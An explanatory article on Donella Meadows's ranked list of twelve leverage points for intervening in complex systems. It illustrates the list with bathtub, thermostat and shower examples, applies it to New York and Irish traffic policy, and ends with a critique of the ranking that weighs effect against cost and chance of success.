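# Leverage points: where to intervene in a complex system

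## Systems, feedback and the origin of the list

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small shift can produce a large change. The term comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts together produce behaviour that none of them produces alone. Much of its present use is due to the American systems analyst Donella Meadows (1941–2001), who taught environmental studies at Dartmouth College and directed the Sustainability Institute in Vermont. Meadows published a ranked list of nine places to intervene in a system in 1997 and a longer version with twelve in 1999. The longer list ranks numbers such as tax rates as weak places to intervene. The strongest are the beliefs from which a society's goals and rules arise, and the ability to step outside any such set of beliefs.

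The ranking presupposes a few ideas about how systems work. Meadows explained most of them with a bathtub.

### Stocks and flows

In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), Meadows described a system as a set of elements, the interconnections between them, and a function or purpose. Sand scattered on a road is not a system, because anyone can add or remove some and still have sand on a road. In a football team, which is a system, replacing every player still leaves a football team, but giving the players the rules of basketball changes the game, and telling them to lose instead of win changes everything they do. The later ranking follows the same order, with players near the bottom, rules well above them and purpose higher still.

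A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a tub, the money in an account or the wood in a forest. Flows fill or drain it. The new level equals the old level plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out. A tub holding 50 gallons that drains at 5 gallons a minute is empty after ten minutes. If someone opens the tap after five minutes and lets in 5 gallons a minute, the level stays at 25 gallons for as long as both flows run. Meadows called this state dynamic equilibrium, because the level stays the same while the water keeps moving.

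A stock can therefore rise through more inflow or less outflow, and Meadows thought people tend to overlook the outflow. A country can make its oil last longer by finding new fields or by burning less. It also follows that stocks change slowly even when flows change at once. A tub takes time to fill even with the tap fully open, and an economy full of oil furnaces cannot switch fuel in the week the price of oil jumps. This slowness is often a nuisance, but it gives people time to notice and correct mistakes.

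Even well-educated people often misjudge how flows change a stock. In an experiment reported in *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems*, John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and colleagues gave graduate students there a graph of people entering and leaving a store. While 94% correctly answered questions that only required reading the two curves, 42% could say when the store held the most and the fewest people. The store is fullest where the curves cross and departures overtake arrivals. In *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, Sterman attributes the mistake to a mental shortcut in which people assume that a system's output moves in step with its input. *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* reports experiments indicating that trouble with graphs, unfamiliar settings and low motivation do not account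 for the errors. Since most of the MIT students misjudged a system with one stock and two flows, intuition is a poor guide to a system as complex as an economy.

### Feedback, goals and delays

A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects the flows into or out of that same stock. There are two kinds.

Balancing feedback pushes a stock back towards a goal. One of Meadows's examples is a cup of coffee in a room at 18°C. The coffee cools quickly at first and then ever more slowly, because the rate of cooling depends on the gap between its temperature and the room's. Its temperature T changes at a rate of −k(T − 18), where k is a constant for the cup. Iced coffee warms up according to the same equation, so the loop closes the gap from either side. A loop that people build on purpose needs a goal, a device that detects departures from it, and a response. In a heating system these are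 the thermostat's setting, the thermostat and the furnace. The loop fails if any of the three is too weak for its task, as the furnace may be when someone opens all the windows in winter.

In reinforcing feedback, by contrast, more of something produces still more of it. Savings that earn 5% interest a year double in about fourteen years, and the second doubling adds twice as much money as the first. Reinforcing feedback can also drive decline, as in soil erosion. Thinner soil supports fewer plants, so fewer roots hold the soil and more of it washes away. Such loops rarely run for ever. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, or earlier if people take precautions.

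In 1997 Meadows still used the engineering terms "negative feedback" for balancing loops and "positive feedback" for reinforcing loops. These terms don't indicate whether a loop's effects are good or bad, and a positive loop can, for example, ruin a fishery.

The ranking depends on distinguishing two senses of "goal". In the narrow sense, a goal is the target of a single balancing loop, such as the 20 degrees set on a thermostat. In the wide sense, it is the purpose of a whole system, which Meadows advised inferring from what the system does, disregarding what is announced. On this test, a government that professes concern for the environment but devotes little money or effort to it does not have environmental protection as its purpose. A system can also have a purpose that no one chose. Meadows's example is a society full of drug addiction and crime, which no one wants but which results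 from the combined actions of dealers, police, addicts and frightened neighbours, each pursuing their own aims.

The last basic idea is delay. In the magazine article *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), which Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted in 2015, Meadows recalled a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. As a result, the temperature swung from hot to cold and back, "punctuated with expletives".

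A numerical example shows why. Suppose the guest wants water at 38°C and feels water at 18°C. Every half minute the guest adjusts the tap by the full gap, but each change takes one minute to reach the shower head. The first adjustment sets the tap to 38. Half a minute later the water is still at 18, so the guest adds another 20 degrees, setting the tap to 58. The water then reaches 38 and the guest leaves the tap alone, but scalding water is already on its way. When it arrives, two corrections bring the tap back down to 18, and the cycle begins again. With these numbers it repeats every three minutes and never settles, although each correction is sensible. If the guest corrects only half the gap each time, the swings die away.

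Meadows saw the same pattern in electricity supply. A power plant takes several years to build and then runs for about thirty, so utilities trying to keep up with fast-changing demand alternate between too much capacity and too little. The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to how fast the stock is changing. A one-minute lag that ruins a shower would make no difference to a forest. When a delay is hard to shorten, as in building a power plant, Meadows usually advised slowing the change that the loop has to keep up with.

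### Jay Forrester's counterintuitive systems

Meadows learned these ideas in the circle of Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at MIT who had worked on feedback controls for radar antennae and gun mounts during the Second World War. *The prophet of unintended consequences* (Fisher, 2005) lists her among his former students. Forrester moved to MIT's new management school in 1956 and founded system dynamics there, the practice of writing a system's stocks, flows and feedback loops as equations and using a computer to work out the consequences. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester says the first case came from General Electric, whose household appliance plants worked three or four shifts in some years and laid off half their staff a few years later. Managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester drew columns for inventories, employees and orders in a notebook, applied the company's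 own hiring and stock-keeping rules week by week, and found that, as in the shower, these ordinary corrections could make employment swing even if customers' orders never changed.

Forrester moved on from companies to cities and then to the world. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued more generally that social systems resist most of the policies people try on them, and that each seems to have a few sensitive points through which its behaviour can change. These points are not where most people expect, and even someone who finds one will probably push it the wrong way.

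Forrester's best-known example was low-cost housing in poor city districts. In the model, cheap housing draws in people who need work and takes up land that employers could have built on. Newcomers arrive until incomes fall far enough to deter others. Poverty then creates pressure for more cheap housing, which repeats the cycle. Forrester concluded that a city should have less of this housing if it wanted to help its poor, at a time when federal policy was to build more.

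The argument depends on how strongly people move in response to housing and on whether employers would use the land. Forrester built the model from assumptions about structure, drawn from months of weekly meetings with people who knew Boston, rather than estimating it from statistical records, and granted that such a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. City officials objected fiercely. A New York official from Harlem told Forrester that there was certainly not too much housing in Harlem but later, in Forrester's account, came to agree and produced a report on how many dwellings in the city stood empty. The empty dwellings are consistent with one step in the argument, abandonment, but do not show that building cheap homes makes a district poorer.

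Forrester's world model has the same strengths and the same weakness. He built it for the Club of Rome, a private group of about fifty people concerned with global problems, and it led to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Meadows co-wrote. In one run, Forrester cut the use of natural resources after 1970 by 75%. After this seemingly beneficial change, population and industry grew until pollution overwhelmed them, and population fell to a sixth of its peak within twenty years. In the run that produced a stable world, he cut the rate of investment by 40%, the birth rate by 50%, pollution by 50% and food production by 20%, all at the same time. Meadows later reduced this to a single leverage point, growth, which the world's leaders had correctly identified but were pushing in the wrong direction. Her summary is fair, but it makes the intervention sound simpler than the combination of cuts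 in the stable run.

Meadows also changed the emphasis of Forrester's lesson. In her 1997 retelling, Forrester says that people know intuitively where the leverage points are, but that "everyone is pushing it in the wrong direction". In 1971 Forrester had written that people also look in the wrong places. The difference matters because a ranking of places may help someone who is looking in the wrong one, but offers little to someone who has found the right one and is about to push it the wrong way.

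### From nine places to twelve

In the early 1990s, governments were negotiating the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), a revised General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which would administer GATT. In an October 1994 column, Meadows argued that the new GATT would push down wages and environmental standards worldwide. The list came out of Meadows's irritation at a meeting on the new trade rules, where people were designing an enormous system without any idea how it would behave. The system was geared to growth, and the proposed safeguards were small adjustments to numbers and weak balancing loops. Meadows went to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene in a system. One person called the list brilliant, and another was puzzled by it.

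Meadows explained the list in the winter 1997 issue of *Whole Earth* magazine, in an article titled *Places to Intervene in a System (in increasing order of effectiveness)*. The numbers count down from the weakest place to the strongest. By then she had added a tenth entry, numbered 0, for the power to transcend paradigms, which are the shared and mostly unstated beliefs on which a system rests. The 1999 version has twelve entries.

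| Place to intervene | Number in 1997 | Number in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers (subsidies, taxes, standards) | 9 | 12 |
| Sizes of buffers | part of 8 | 11 |
| Structure of material stocks and flows | 8 | 10 |
| Lengths of delays | part of 9 | 9 |
| Balancing feedback loops | 7 | 8 |
| Reinforcing feedback loops | 6 | 7 |
| Information flows | 5 | 6 |
| Rules | 4 | 5 |
| Self-organisation | 3 | 4 |
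| Goals | 2 | 3 |
| Paradigm | 1 | 2 |
| Power to transcend paradigms | 0 | 1 |

The revision expanded the list from nine places to twelve using ideas already in the 1997 text. One of the three additions was the old number 0, which received a proper rank. The other two, delays and buffers, had appeared as special cases inside other entries. The ten original entries kept their relative order.

Two special cases, delays and buffers, moved between the 1997 and 1999 lists. In 1997 Meadows treated delay as probably the most common kind of critical number, which placed it in the bottom category. The 1999 list ranks delays three places higher, above the physical layout of the system. In 1997 buffers, which are stocks large enough to steady a system, were a possible exception that gave material stocks and flows some leverage. In 1999 they rank below the physical layout. Both changes are in the lower,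 more mechanical half of the list. Meadows did not reorder the upper half, which contains the boldest claims.

The list appeared again in the 2008 book, as a chapter titled *Leverage Points*, where the loops have their present names, balancing and reinforcing.

### Meadows's cautions

In the 1997 article, Meadows called the list tentative and its order "slithery", and acknowledged exceptions to every item. Meadows offered it as an invitation to think more broadly about change, not as a recipe for finding leverage points, and said that no quick or easy formula for finding them existed. Meadows wrote that analysts would model the system and find its leverage points if given a few months or years, but that hardly anybody would believe them.

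So Meadows never meant the list to replace the study of a particular system, and did not use it that way. She wrote that having the list for years had not made her a "Superwoman", and that she ran up and down it, trying leverage points wherever she found them. She also warned that the higher a leverage point is on the list, the more the system resists changing it, so a reader who goes straight to the top should expect the most opposition.

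The 2008 book contains a further caution, in a passage that is not about the list. Meadows wrote that asking whether elements, interconnections or purposes matter most is "an unsystemic question", because all are essential and all interact, but went on to say that purpose is often the most decisive and the elements are often the least. Meadows seems to have been comfortable with both ideas. They are hard to reconcile with a strict ranking but fit more easily with a rule of thumb, which is closer to what Meadows offered. Meadows distilled the order at a flip chart from decades of modelling by many analysts. Nobody had compared interventions at different places in a system and measured which achieved more.

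The list nevertheless found its largest following among researchers. Sustainability science studies how societies and the natural environment affect each other, and how people can meet their needs without wearing out the ecosystems they depend on. Researchers in the field took up the list in earnest in the 2010s, when David Abson and colleagues regrouped its twelve places into four realms and argued that most policy aims at the weak ones.

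## The twelve places to intervene, from weakest to strongest

Meadows listed places to intervene rather than policies. *Drivers of sustainability transformations* (Linnér and Wibeck, 2021) distinguishes the leverage point, which is the place, from the intervention, which is the particular piece of policy that acts there. One policy can therefore act at several places. A tax can also be a weak intervention in one setting and a strong one in another, depending on what it does there.

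### Numbers, buffers and physical layout

The weakest place, number 12, is parameters, the numbers that set how strongly or how fast something in the system acts. Tax rates, the minimum wage and the area of land a country conserves each year are examples. In the bathtub, a parameter is how far someone has opened the tap. Meadows's main example is the US national debt, a stock that grows by the size of each year's deficit. Congress and the president spend most of their time arguing over taxes and spending, yet by her account the debt had kept growing under both parties, only at different speeds. She also considered replacing people a low-level change, since new people with the same information, goals and rules will set the parameters in much the same way.

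Meadows ranked parameters as the weakest leverage point because changing them rarely changes a system's long-term behavior. The Federal Reserve, for instance, keeps adjusting interest rates and business cycles continue, though we can't tell from this how much worse the cycles would be if the Fed left rates alone. Meadows granted that parameters can matter a great deal in the short term and to people they directly affect, such as workers on the minimum wage.

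Meadows made an exception for any parameter that moves into a range where it sets off something higher on the list, because it then becomes a leverage point. Some parameters also control the gain of a reinforcing loop, meaning how much more each round of the loop produces. Birth rates do both. If a population has a birth rate of 3% a year and a death rate of 1%, it grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. Cutting the birth rate to 2.5% stretches the doubling time to about 46 years, but the population still grows. Cutting it below 1% makes the population shrink. Meadows thought such critical numbers were much rarer than people suppose, because most systems operate far from the ranges where a number would tip them into different behaviour.

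Number 11 is the size of buffers, which are stocks large enough relative to their flows to steady the system. Rivers flood catastrophically more often than lakes because a lake holds far more water than runs in and out. A shop can survive two weeks without deliveries if it holds thirty days of stock, but not if it holds three. The size of a buffer determines how much a change in flow affects the system, while parameters set the size of the flow itself.

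Meadows called the power of buffers "sometimes magical" but ranked them low because most are physical and hard to change. Nobody can quickly enlarge a reservoir behind a concrete dam, for example. A buffer can also be too big. Large inventories cost money to keep and make a business slow to respond, so many firms turned to just-in-time deliveries and accepted an occasional shortage.

Number 10 is the physical structure of stocks and flows, meaning what connects to what. This differs from buffer size, since a water company can build a bigger tank in the same place without changing the layout. Meadows's example is the Hungarian road system, in which all traffic from one side of the country to the other had to pass through central Budapest. Traffic lights and speed limits could do little about the resulting pollution and delay. Layout has an enormous effect, but Meadows again gave a low rank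 to something that is hard to change. Rebuilding is usually the slowest and most expensive kind of change, and some structures cannot be changed at all. A large generation of children will fill the schools, then the job market, then the pension system, whatever a government does. Meadows saw the leverage in designing the structure properly in the first place. Afterwards, people can only learn where its bottlenecks are and avoid straining them.

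### Delays and the strength of feedback loops

Number 9 is the length of delays relative to how fast the system changes. In the London shower, a delay only made the temperature swing. Delays do more harm where a system has a threshold beyond which damage is irreversible, because people may cross it before they get the warning. A pollutant dumped on land, for example, can take a long time to reach the groundwater, and by the time somebody detects it in a well, more is already on its way.

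Meadows wrote that she would have ranked delays higher if people could change them more easily. People can't do much about how long a child or a forest takes to grow. In such cases she usually advised slowing the change instead, which is why she ranked growth rates above delays. She warned that anyone who can change a delay should first check whether to shorten or lengthen it. A shorter delay can make things worse if it leads people to react to every fluctuation.

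A delay affects when a correction arrives, while number 8, the strength of balancing feedback loops, is about how large and accurate that correction is relative to the disturbance. Readers often confuse number 8 with number 12, because the strength of a loop is also a number.

Suppose a room loses 2°C an hour to the cold outside. The thermostat is set to 20°C, and the furnace adds 0.5 × (20 − T) degrees an hour, where T is the room's temperature. The room settles at 16°C, where the furnace adds as much heat as the room loses. The owner can raise this to 18°C either by running a small electric heater that adds a steady 1 degree an hour, or by doubling the furnace's response to 1 × (20 − T). If the weather then turns colder and the room loses 4 degrees an hour, it falls to 14°C with the extra heater but only to 16°C with the stronger furnace response.

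The heater's output is a parameter (number 12) because it stays the same whatever the temperature. The furnace's response belongs at number 8 because it determines how strongly a flow reacts to the stock. Both gave the same result in the original weather and differed only when conditions changed.

Meadows ranked balancing loops above the first four places because they belong to a system's information and controls, where she found more leverage than in its physical parts. She stressed that a loop's strength depends on the size of the disturbance it has to correct. Traditional controls on fishing, for example, were sufficient until sonar and drift nets allowed a few boats to catch the last fish. People also remove loops that seldom operate, such as emergency systems, because they look like a waste of money. Removing them has no immediate effect, but it narrows the range of conditions the system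 can survive.

Number 7 is the gain of reinforcing loops. Meadows ranked it above balancing loops because slowing a runaway process is usually more effective than strengthening the forces that oppose it, and gives those forces time to work. Her social example is a loop she called "success to the successful". Rich people collect interest, pay accountants to reduce their taxes, and leave their children money and a good education, all of which helps the next generation grow even richer. She regarded antipoverty programmes as weak balancing loops opposing this strong reinforcing one. She expected more from inheritance tax, progressive income tax and good public schools because they reduce the gain of the reinforcing loop itself.

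Taxes appear at more than one place on the list. Meadows named them as typical parameters at number 12, put pollution taxes among the ways to strengthen a balancing loop at number 8, and used inheritance tax to illustrate number 7. A tax's rank depends on what it does, so a policy can't be ranked by its name alone. Adding a percentage point to a sales tax adjusts a flow of revenue, while an inheritance tax high enough to stop fortunes compounding from one generation to the next acts on a feedback loop.

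### Information, rules and the power to change them

Number 6 is the structure of information flows, or who has access to information and who does not. An intervention here adds a missing connection, giving people new information they can act on. Meadows's favourite example was a group of Dutch houses with the electricity meter in the front hall instead of the basement. Strengthening a loop, by contrast, improves a connection that already exists, for instance by making a thermostat more accurate.

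In fisheries, people deciding whether to invest in another boat get little information about how many fish are left. They do know the price of fish, but it rises as fish become scarce, which makes it profitable to catch the last of them. Meadows therefore called for information about the fish population, and added that information has to reach the right place in a compelling form. Telling everyone who pumps from an aquifer that the water level is falling might start a race to pump the rest. A water price that rises steeply once people pump faster than the aquifer refills would work better.

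Meadows gave two reasons for this rank: missing information is among the most common causes of malfunction, and supplying it is usually much cheaper and easier than rebuilding infrastructure. The obstacle is that people in power tend to dislike it, since it makes them answerable for their decisions. This category overlaps somewhat with number 8 in Meadows's own text. She listed the US Freedom of Information Act among the ways to strengthen a balancing loop, although it works by giving citizens access to information they lacked.

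Rules, at number 5, set a system's scope, boundaries and degrees of freedom through incentives, punishments and constraints. Information lets people behave differently, but rules determine what they may do and what happens to them if they do something else. Meadows ranked constitutions as the strongest social rules, followed by laws, punishments, incentives and informal agreements. To show why rules rank so high, she asked students to imagine a college where students graded the teachers, where a class received one grade as a group, or where professors earned tenure by solving real-world problems instead of publishing papers. Almost everyone would behave differently, even with the same people and buildings.

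Number 4 is self-organisation, a system's power to change its own structure, for example by adding new physical structures, feedback loops or rules. In living things this power is evolution, and in economies and societies it is technical advance or social revolution. It needs a varied stock of raw material, such as genes or ideas, and a way to test and select among them. Meadows ranked it above all the earlier points because a system that can change its own structure can survive almost any disturbance. She thought the loss of species and cultures far more serious than most people do, because each loss shrinks the stock from which new forms can come.

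Linnér and Wibeck associate technological innovation mostly with numbers 9 and 8, because a new technology often shortens a delay or strengthens a corrective loop. A society's continuing ability to invent belongs at number 4, self-organisation, but a new device by itself does not.

A dispute over speed limits in New York City shows the difference between a rule and the power to change rules. The limit of 20 or 25 miles an hour is a parameter, and the law that obliges drivers to obey it is a rule. The authority to change them ranks above both, and until recently the city could not lower its limit below 25 without the state's permission. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Again Seeks to Let New York City Lower Its Speed Limits* (2024), the bill then before the state legislature, known as Sammy's Law, would only allow the city to lower the limit, not lower it directly. The law passed that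 spring. It lets the city go down to 20 on most streets, though wide roads outside Manhattan stay at 25, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators, advocates celebrate passage of Sammy's law* (2024).

New York has used this power sparingly. Brule (2026) reported in *Sweeping The City* that by October 2026 the city had applied the law to one whole neighbourhood, in Lower Manhattan, and to scattered stretches of street, many outside schools. Seventeen community boards, which represent more than two million residents, had asked for lower limits across their districts. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he supported a citywide change but that it required the City Council to amend the city's code. The authority is therefore divided among several bodies, and it has no effect on traffic speeds until they use it.

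Brule notes that the city's school-zone cameras penalise only drivers who exceed the limit by at least 11 miles an hour, so a driver can do 30 in a 20-mile-an-hour zone without a camera ticket. Lowering that threshold, a change at number 12, could make the existing rule much stricter in practice without rewriting it.

### Goals, paradigms and stepping outside them

Number 3 is the goal of the whole system. Self-organisation lets a system change, and the goal gives that change a direction. Meadows ranked goals above self-organisation because everything lower on the list adapts to serve them. An empire or corporation that aims to control more and more of the world will shape its rules, its information flows and even its inventions to that end. She argued that making profits, which most companies would name as their goal, is really a rule they must follow to stay in business. She inferred from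 their behaviour that their goal was to grow and to bring customers, suppliers and regulators under their control.

Meadows thought that putting a new person in an old system usually changes little, but that someone at the top may be able to reset the system's goal. Her example was Ronald Reagan, who said repeatedly that the aim was to get government off people's backs. She thought the lasting change in American public debate showed the power of stating a new goal and insisting on it. She also conceded that the rise of corporate power over government let him get away with it, which makes it hard to say how much one leader did.

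The goals people declare for a system often differ from the goal its behaviour reveals. The OECD's *Redesigning Ireland's Transport for Net Zero* applies Meadows's list to Irish transport policy and infers from the system's behaviour that it serves mobility, meaning more and faster travel. The report concludes that it should instead serve accessibility, meaning that people can easily reach the places they need. Policy makers may never have aimed for heavy traffic and high emissions, but between 2006 and 2019 Ireland spent about twice as much on roads for cars as on public transport, walking and cycling. The number of cars per 1,000 people rose from 203 in 1982 to 444 in 2020.

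The evidence from New York is more mixed. In September 2026 the NYC Mayor's Office announced a ten-year plan with more than 100 policies to prevent deaths and serious injuries (*Mayor Mamdani Unveils Vision Zero Reimagined to Make Streets Safer*, 2026). On the same day, Rivlin-Nadler reported that the mayor could not explain why the police had all but stopped ticketing drivers (*Mamdani's Vision Zero Revamp*, 2026). The lack of tickets on its own suggests that safety is not the goal, but the city is also installing hundreds of 15-mile-an-hour zones at schools, and traffic deaths are 30% below their level before the original Vision Zero programme began in 2014. Agencies within a city government may pursue different goals.

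Results alone can mislead anyone trying to infer a system's goal. The heated room settled at 16°C although its thermostat was set to 20°C, because the furnace was too weak. An observer looking only at the temperature would have concluded that the goal was 16°C. Meadows's test of money and effort is more informative because it shows how a system responds when it misses its supposed goal, so the Irish spending figures are better evidence of the goal than the traffic itself.

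Number 2 is the paradigm, the set of shared beliefs that makes a system's goal seem obviously worth pursuing. Meadows's examples include the beliefs that growth is good and that a person can own land. People seldom state such beliefs because everyone around them already holds them. As an illustration, Meadows cites Forrester's view that the wording of a country's tax law makes little difference, because exemptions, complications or cheating will bring what people actually pay close to what their society considers fair.

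Meadows ranked paradigms so high because she saw them as the source of everything lower on the list. She acknowledged that they could be placed at the bottom instead, since they are harder to change than anything else. She replied that changing a mind is not physical, expensive or necessarily slow, and that one person can do it in a millisecond, but added that whole societies resist such changes harder than they resist anything else. She had ranked buffers, layout and delays low because they are hard to change, but she did not apply that reasoning to paradigms.

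Number 1 is the power to transcend paradigms. Someone who does this holds every paradigm loosely, including their own, rather than replacing one set of beliefs with another. They accept that each paradigm is a limited view of a world too large for anyone to understand fully. Meadows compared this to what Buddhists call enlightenment. She ranked it first because a person who regards no paradigm as the true one is free to choose whichever serves their purpose, which she called "radical empowerment".

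This is the hardest of the twelve to use. Meadows mentioned people who throw off addictions, bring down empires or get burned at the stake, but she named no institution that changed because its members had learned to hold their beliefs loosely. Linnér and Wibeck compared four published lists of ways to transform societies and found less sign of this place than of the others. Unlike the others, it is an ability of the people who intervene rather than a part of the system like a stock or a rule.

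### One city's traffic at all twelve places

The table applies the list to car traffic in one city. Most of the interventions are illustrations. They follow Meadows's order, which isn't based on measurements of how much each would reduce traffic.

| Number and place | What it is in city traffic | An intervention there |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Parameters | The amount of a toll, the figure on a speed sign | Raise an existing toll from $9 to $10 |
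| 11. Buffers | Spare road capacity compared with the flow of cars | Widen a road so that it can absorb the rush hour |
| 10. Physical structure | Which streets connect to which | Put in barriers so that cars cannot cut through a residential area |
| 9. Delays | The years between worsening congestion and a new alternative to driving | Open a bus lane in months while the rail line is under construction |
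| 8. Balancing loops | Congestion puts some people off driving | Charge a toll that rises automatically as traffic thickens |
| 7. Reinforcing loops | Fewer bus passengers bring in less money, service gets worse, and more passengers leave | Pay for buses from another source, so that lost fares no longer cut service |
| 6. Information flows | Who learns how people drive | Send speed-camera records to the officials who decide on driving licences |
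| 5. Rules | Who may use which part of the street | Reserve lanes for buses and bicycles |
| 4. Self-organisation | Who can rewrite the rules and try out new designs | Give the city authority to set its own speed limits |
| 3. Goals | What the transport system works towards | Judge projects by what people can reach, not by how fast cars move |
| 2. Paradigm | The belief that streets are naturally for cars | Challenge that belief in public and show streets that work differently |
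| 1. Transcending paradigms | The ability to see every view of streets as partial | Have planners work from several rival views and treat none as final |

Real interventions often fit more than one row. *NYC lawmakers want 'low-traffic neighborhoods' with more speed humps, street changes* (Nessen, 2026) describes a bill introduced in New York's City Council in September 2026 that would require the transportation department to install speed humps, medians or barriers in five neighbourhoods so that drivers could not cut through. The bill is a rule for the department, but drivers would experience it as a physical change to the streets.

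The OECD classes road widening as a buffer because extra capacity lets the system cope with more cars without addressing why people drive, but its effects go well beyond that because drivers respond to the extra space. The OECD's *Policy categorisation from a systems lens* describes how congestion creates pressure to build roads, which shorten journeys and make driving more attractive. More people then buy cars and drive further until the congestion returns. Ireland has widened and upgraded its M50 motorway several times, and it is still constantly congested. The OECD found no studies that measured this effect in Ireland, so the M50 is an example of the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is there.

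The same loop appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic, without any new roads. According to Transport & Environment's *Mobility policy needs systems thinking*, Dutch motorway traffic fell by 15% after the first severe lockdown, and use of public transport fell by three quarters. Within a few weeks people noticed that the traffic jams had gone and began to drive more, some of them instead of taking public transport. Congestion had been acting as a balancing loop that limited the number of cars. Widening a road weakens that loop, at least for a time, so an intervention at number 11 changes what happens at number 8.

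New York's congestion charge is harder to place because it combines a new rule with a parameter. The rule is that drivers pay to enter Manhattan below 60th Street, which had no entry charge before January 2025. The parameter is the amount, $9 for most cars at peak times. *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), from the MTA, the transport authority that runs the scheme and receives the money, reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. The charge seems to have changed behaviour considerably, but because the rule was new, the fall doesn't show that parameters are a stronger place to intervene than claimed. The difference between day and night rates is a better test of a parameter's effect. Large trucks pay $21.60 by day and $5.40 at night, and Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong* (2026) reports that this seems to have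 helped move deliveries to the night.

The charge also involves stronger leverage points. In its first year it raised more than $550 million for public transport, which helps counter the loop in which poor service drives passengers away. The state legislature approved the charge in 2019, but the city waited more than five years for any effect. The federal transportation department also approved the scheme but later tried to end it, which led to a dispute over who has power over the rule.

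The effect of a price depends on the system around it. In Ireland, where most infrastructure serves cars and driving is usually the quickest way to travel, the OECD expects road pricing to slow the growth of traffic but not to move most people out of their cars. Manhattan already had a dense network of trains and buses when its toll began. Streetsblog NYC reports that researchers at Cornell University suggest this network may explain why pollution fell further there than under similar schemes in London and Stockholm. If they are right, part of the apparent strength of a parameter, the toll, comes from physical structure that New Yorkers built over the previous century.

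## What the ranking measures and whether it holds

"Leverage" can mean at least three things, and Meadows's list does not distinguish between them. It can mean the size of the effect if the change is made, the effect per unit of effort, or the effect weighted by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Banning private cars would cut a city's traffic more than any toll could, so its leverage is very high in the first sense. But a mayor who tried it would spend years on the fight and probably lose, so its leverage could be low in the other two.

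Meadows defines a leverage point as a place where a small shift produces a large change. This leaves open how much effort the shift takes, which can be a great deal. Amending one sentence of a constitution, for example, changes very little text but may take a generation of campaigning.

### Difficulty counts against some places only

The reasons Meadows gave for individual ranks draw on different meanings of the word.

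| Place | Meadows's reason for the rank | What the reason measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Parameters | Changing them rarely alters long-term behaviour | Size of effect |
| 11. Buffers | Powerful, but mostly physical and hard to change | Effort |
| 10. Physical structure | Enormous effect, but slow and expensive to rebuild | Effort |
| 9. Delays | Would rank higher if people could change them more easily | Effort |
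| 6. Information flows | Often missing, and cheaper to supply than new infrastructure | Effect per unit of effort |
| 3. Goals | Everything lower on the list adapts to serve them | Size of effect |
| 2. Paradigm | The source of everything lower on the list | Size of effect |

Neither size of effect nor effect per unit of effort, applied consistently to the reasons Meadows gave, produces the order she published. Physical structure and delays would have to move up if the list measured only the size of the effect. If it measured effect per unit of effort, paradigms might fall a long way, because societies resist changing them so hard.

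Meadows defends the high rank for paradigms by arguing that changing a mind need not be expensive or slow, which is somewhat persuasive. No argument can make a child grow up faster, but resistance to an idea can disappear. Beliefs can also spread from person to person without further effort from whoever started them, whereas each new reservoir has to be built.

One person's mind can change in a millisecond, but a paradigm is shared by many people. Suppose that changing a mind takes an hour of conversation, and that half of a country's 40 million adults must change theirs before its goals and rules follow. That comes to 20 million hours, or about 10,000 working years. The total falls if the people who change their minds persuade others, and rises if they drift back to the old belief because everyone around them still holds it. We can't tell which will happen from how fast one person can change.

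Meadows also chose hard examples of physical change, a concrete dam and a national road network, but an easy example of paradigm change, a single person. Some physical changes are easy too. A shop can enlarge its buffer by ordering more stock, and a city can change which streets connect by putting out a few barriers. If she had compared examples of similar scale, physical changes would have looked easier and paradigm change harder.

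### Why a larger effect is not enough

The case for using the ranking as a guide to action has three steps:

1. Higher places shape lower ones.
2. Changing a higher place therefore changes more of the system.
3. People who want a large change should therefore move their effort up the list.

*Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, describes the leverage points as a nested hierarchy. Paradigms and goals shape a system's design, which shapes its feedback, which determines what parameters people can adjust. This is plausible, but lower levels also influence higher ones. Large fortunes, which grow through a reinforcing loop (number 7 on Meadows's list), can buy influence over tax law (number 5). According to Meadows, Reagan could change the goal of government partly because corporate power had already grown.

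*Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* claims that even minor changes at deep leverage points, roughly the upper part of the list, can alter the behaviour of the whole system. This holds only if changes lower on the list follow. *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations* found that projects aimed at people's values and behaviour had limited potential to transform anything when they lacked concrete steps that were easy to carry out.

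Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because neither premise covers cost or the chance of success. Advocates of intervening higher on the list generally accept that it is harder. *Inside-out sustainability*, which calls for more attention to people's inner lives, describes deep leverage points as more difficult to work with, and *Earth stewardship* treats feasibility and potential impact separately. If effect and difficulty both increase towards the top of the list, whether to move up depends on which increases faster.

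A simple formula combines the three meanings:

**expected leverage = probability of success × effect ÷ cost**

If one change has 100 times the effect of another but costs 20 times as much and is a tenth as likely to succeed, it has half the expected leverage. The expected effect is divided by cost because budgets are limited. As *How to Decide Whether to Move Species Threatened by Climate Change* points out, choosing the options with the largest expected benefit does not necessarily achieve the most with the money available.

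A hypothetical town wants fewer car trips and has $1 million, enough for one of two plans. Raising the existing parking charges would cut 300,000 trips a year and has an 80% chance of success, so the expected reduction is 240,000 trips. A campaign against the belief that streets are naturally for cars would cut 5 million trips a year if it worked, but it has a 2% chance of success, so the expected reduction is 100,000. Changing the parameter (the parking charges) therefore has more than twice the expected leverage of changing the paradigm (the belief about streets), although changing the paradigm would have almost seventeen times the effect if it succeeded.

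The campaign would be the better choice if its chance of success were above 4.8%. Two planners who agree about everything else could therefore choose differently because one puts the chance at 2% and the other at 6%, and probably neither could show the other to be wrong. Forrester worried about pushing in the wrong direction, and that risk matters more at places with large effects. If the campaign also had a 3% chance of provoking a backlash that added 5 million trips, the town should expect it to increase traffic by 50,000 trips a year.

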